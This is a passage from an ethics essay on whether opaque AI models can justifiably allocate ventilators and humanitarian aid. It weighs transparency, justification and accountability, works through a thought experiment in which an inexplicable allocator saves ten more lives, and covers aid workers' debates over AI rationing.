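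Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal in an American federal court. The appeal judges check whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues also point out that knowing how a system works isn't enough for trust. If a public and otherwise fair formula for allocating organs cut people's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, everyone could understand the formula, and understanding it would make them trust it less.

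This is right about transparency, but it makes justification look easier than it is in allocation. Saving the most lives, saving the most years of life, and first come, first served all have serious defenders, and each of the five patients in the ward gets a ventilator under at least one of these rules. If the hospital could choose its justification after seeing the model's ranking, it could defend giving a ventilator to any of them. The appeal judges have a law that existed before the trial. To be in a similar position, the hospital would have to adopt its policy before running the model.

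A model's ranking could match a hospital's policy by luck. Suppose the policy is to save the most years of life, and the model puts patient B last because the notes mention a care home. The policy also puts B last, so the hospital can justify refusing B. But next week the model might put a 30-year-old last for the same reason, which the policy would not support. Being able to justify the decision about B is therefore not enough reason to trust the model.

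Checking every ranking against the policy would catch such cases if the policy were precise enough. But a policy that precise could produce the ranking by itself, and the hospital would need the model only for the predictions the policy uses. If the policy is vaguer, several rankings will be consistent with it, and the model's unexplained choice between them will decide who gets a ventilator. A hospital with a precise rule to check against can therefore do without the operative reason. If it has no such rule, the second premise is hard to reject, because only the operative reason distinguishes the patient who got the ventilator from the one who didn't.

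### Whether people are opaque too

The third premise fits the evidence, since no current method can reliably recover why a general language model ranked one patient above another. The usual objection is that people are no better. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from AI than from human decision-makers is a double standard. In Durán and Jongsma's summary of the argument, it is wrong to assume that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. A doctor may sincerely explain a choice afterwards and still leave out what influenced it. Doctors also take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they couldn't fully explain.

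The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that it is sometimes justified to hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. Three differences between the ward's model and a clinician seem to matter for allocation.

People can question a clinician and hold her to her answers. If she says she ranked a patient last because of kidney failure, the patient's daughter can point out that the patient's kidneys are healthy, and the clinician has to change the decision or find a better reason. A language model can also answer questions, but its next ranking may not be consistent with its answers. The model is easier to investigate in one respect, because an auditor can run it a thousand times on the same case with one fact changed, while a clinician would remember the case.

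People can also hold a clinician responsible. The risk of losing her licence gives her a reason to be careful, which a model lacks. The hospital and the supplier can both be held liable for what the model does, so this difference matters less than it seems to. It becomes serious if each of them can blame the other, or if the clinician takes the blame for a ranking she had no time to check.

The last difference is scale. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has its own triage doctor, and each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving lower priority to dialysis patients. On average, two or three hospitals have the fault, and if the doctors' faults are independent, the chance that ten or more have it is below one in a thousand. If all 50 hospitals instead use one model with the same 5% chance of the fault, the average is the same, but there is a 5% chance that every hospital has the fault at once. A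 patient who went to another hospital for a second opinion would then be assessed by the same faulty model. The maker of a shared model can correct a fault everywhere once somebody finds it, but this helps less in an emergency, which may be over before anyone does.

The objection refutes the view that human decisions are transparent, but it doesn't show that a hospital can treat the model like another doctor. It may be a better reason to expect fuller explanations from doctors than to accept weaker ones from models.

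Buijsman suggests a way to accept the third premise without giving up opaque models. Only the final decision needs an explanation, so a hospital should avoid reducing clinicians to checking a model's output. The model could instead flag a fact in the notes that the clinician had missed, or alert her that a patient is getting worse. She would then decide for reasons she could state without referring to the model. This would meet most of both sides' demands, but it gives up any benefit of letting the model's output override her judgment.

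### An allocator that saves ten more lives

A thought experiment shows how much that benefit might matter. In a crisis, 1,000 patients need ventilators and only 400 ventilators are available. If hospitals follow a published rule, 500 patients survive, compared with 510 if they follow an AI allocator whose choices nobody can explain.

The ten additional lives are a net figure. Suppose the two systems agree about 350 of the ventilators and give the other 50 to different people. A ventilator raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points for each of the 50 patients the rule would choose, and by 50 points for each of the 50 the allocator would choose. Switching to the allocator saves 25 people, but 15 others die who would have survived under the rule, and their families would be the ones asking for reasons.

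If the allocator is certain to save ten more lives, refusing to use it is hard to defend. Anyone who refused would have to tell 25 families that their relatives died so that the hospital could give better explanations to others. But the answer depends on the details.

If the gain in survival was measured in ordinary patients, it may not hold after an earthquake or with a new virus. A gain this small is also hard to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 51%, a standard trial would need about 39,000 patients under each system. With 1,000 patients under each, the margin of error would be about 44 lives either way, so hospitals could easily observe a gain of ten lives when the true effect was a loss. In most emergencies, they would be accepting the certain loss of the published rule for a gain they had to take largely on faith.

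**Who bears the losses.** The table compares two versions of the allocator, assuming that 100 of the 1,000 patients are on dialysis.

| | Published rule | Allocator, losses spread evenly | Allocator, losses all among dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 dialysis patients | 40 | 41 | 25 |
| Survivors among 900 other patients | 460 | 469 | 485 |
| All survivors | 500 | 510 | 510 |

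In the even version, every group's chance of survival rises by about one percentage point. Before the crisis, everyone would have had a reason to want the allocator, including the people it later refused. The hospital can tell them, "We used the system that gave you the best chance," and they could accept that as a relevant reason for the procedure. In the other version, dialysis patients' chance falls from 40% to 25%, so the hospital can't say that to them. It might still defend the result by saying that more people lived, but it would need to do so openly, as it would if a published rule had taken 50 ventilators away from dialysis patients. The total is 510 in both versions, so a hospital that looked only at the total could adopt the second one without knowing that it lowered dialysis patients' chance of survival.

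Suppose that giving out all the ventilators by lottery would save 460 people. If there were no acceptable published rule, the lottery would be the only alternative to the allocator, and 50 more people would die under a procedure that everyone understood, instead of ten. Few people would think that worth it. A smaller lottery is more attractive. The hospitals could run both the published rule and the allocator, give out the 350 ventilators on which they agree, and toss a coin over each of the other 50 to decide which system to follow. If the gain is real, 505 people would survive on average. Each patient in dispute would have an even chance, and the hospital could truthfully tell those who lost that a coin toss had decided it.

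The coin tosses would also show whether the allocator is better. Because they focus on patients about whom the systems disagree, about 400 tosses would give the same 80% chance of detecting the gain, and this would take around 8,000 patients instead of 78,000. Hospitals would have to agree to the tosses before the crisis, and some families would object to them when a doctor had a view. But tossing coins would be a better response to an unproven gain than ignoring it or trusting it.

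The example assumes that the public wants to save the most lives. If it also cares about years of life, or about patients who have already had less than their share of care, then 510 survivors might not be a better result than 500. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, but judging by the table, this seems workable only after people agree on which outcomes to count. Hospitals should also ask analysts to look for a readable rule that saves the extra ten patients. Rudin would expect them to find one quite often, and then nobody would have to choose between saving more lives and being able to explain the decisions.

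### The debate among aid workers

Aid organisations face a similar choice with far less money than before. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, reports that official humanitarian aid fell by 36% in a year, to $15 billion, and that the UN now prioritises 88 million of the roughly 500 million people in dire need. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) describes AI as becoming "the technology of humanitarian austerity" because it promises to do more with less.

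Annan, of the International Rescue Committee, wants aid organisations to be among AI's strongest advocates. One of the committee's projects uses AI and satellite images to find children missing from census records so health workers can vaccinate them. It also adjusts delivery routes as conditions change. Annan says it could find 10% to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%. Pilots were due to start in Somalia. Annan's conditions are evidence from testing, publication of failures, and systems that staff can audit and override.

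Kapila accepts AI for logistics and for acting early, such as sending cash to families before a predicted flood. But Kapila thinks rationing aid is a moral act that nobody can code, because people disagree about what "life-saving" means and whom it should cover. A model trained on past data would also give forgotten crises low priority because agencies forgot them. Kapila concedes that aid workers already ration with severity scores and spreadsheets, but says a person who does this at least feels the weight of the decision. That feeling is of little use to a family that gets no food unless it leads the official to review the case.

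Others take positions between these two. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) find it convincing that ethical AI could help agencies collect and analyse data. World Vision, a children's charity, says no algorithm should make the final decision on whether a family receives assistance.

Kapila's own example is more about appeals than explanation. Razia, in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, wrongly lost her place on a food register. A chatbot looked into her case and passed it to a person, who restored her place within a day. Azmat, an elderly refugee, lost his food aid because he couldn't update his biometric data, and he had no way to reach a human. The reason for cutting Azmat off was clear, so a better explanation would not have helped him, but a person with the power to put him back on the register could have.

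The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Annan doesn't propose that a model should decide which families eat. The difficulty for both is that logistics and rationing overlap, because a vaccination team's route is also an allocation decision. The team can check the model's prediction of where the missing children are, because it either finds them or doesn't. Choosing to minimise the cost per child, however, is a value judgement. If it costs $5 to vaccinate a child near the road and $20 to reach one in the hills, $1,000 will cover 200 children near the road or 50 in the hills, and a model that minimises cost will leave the hills until last. Some agencies would accept that and others would not, but any agency could write down its choice before the model plans a route.
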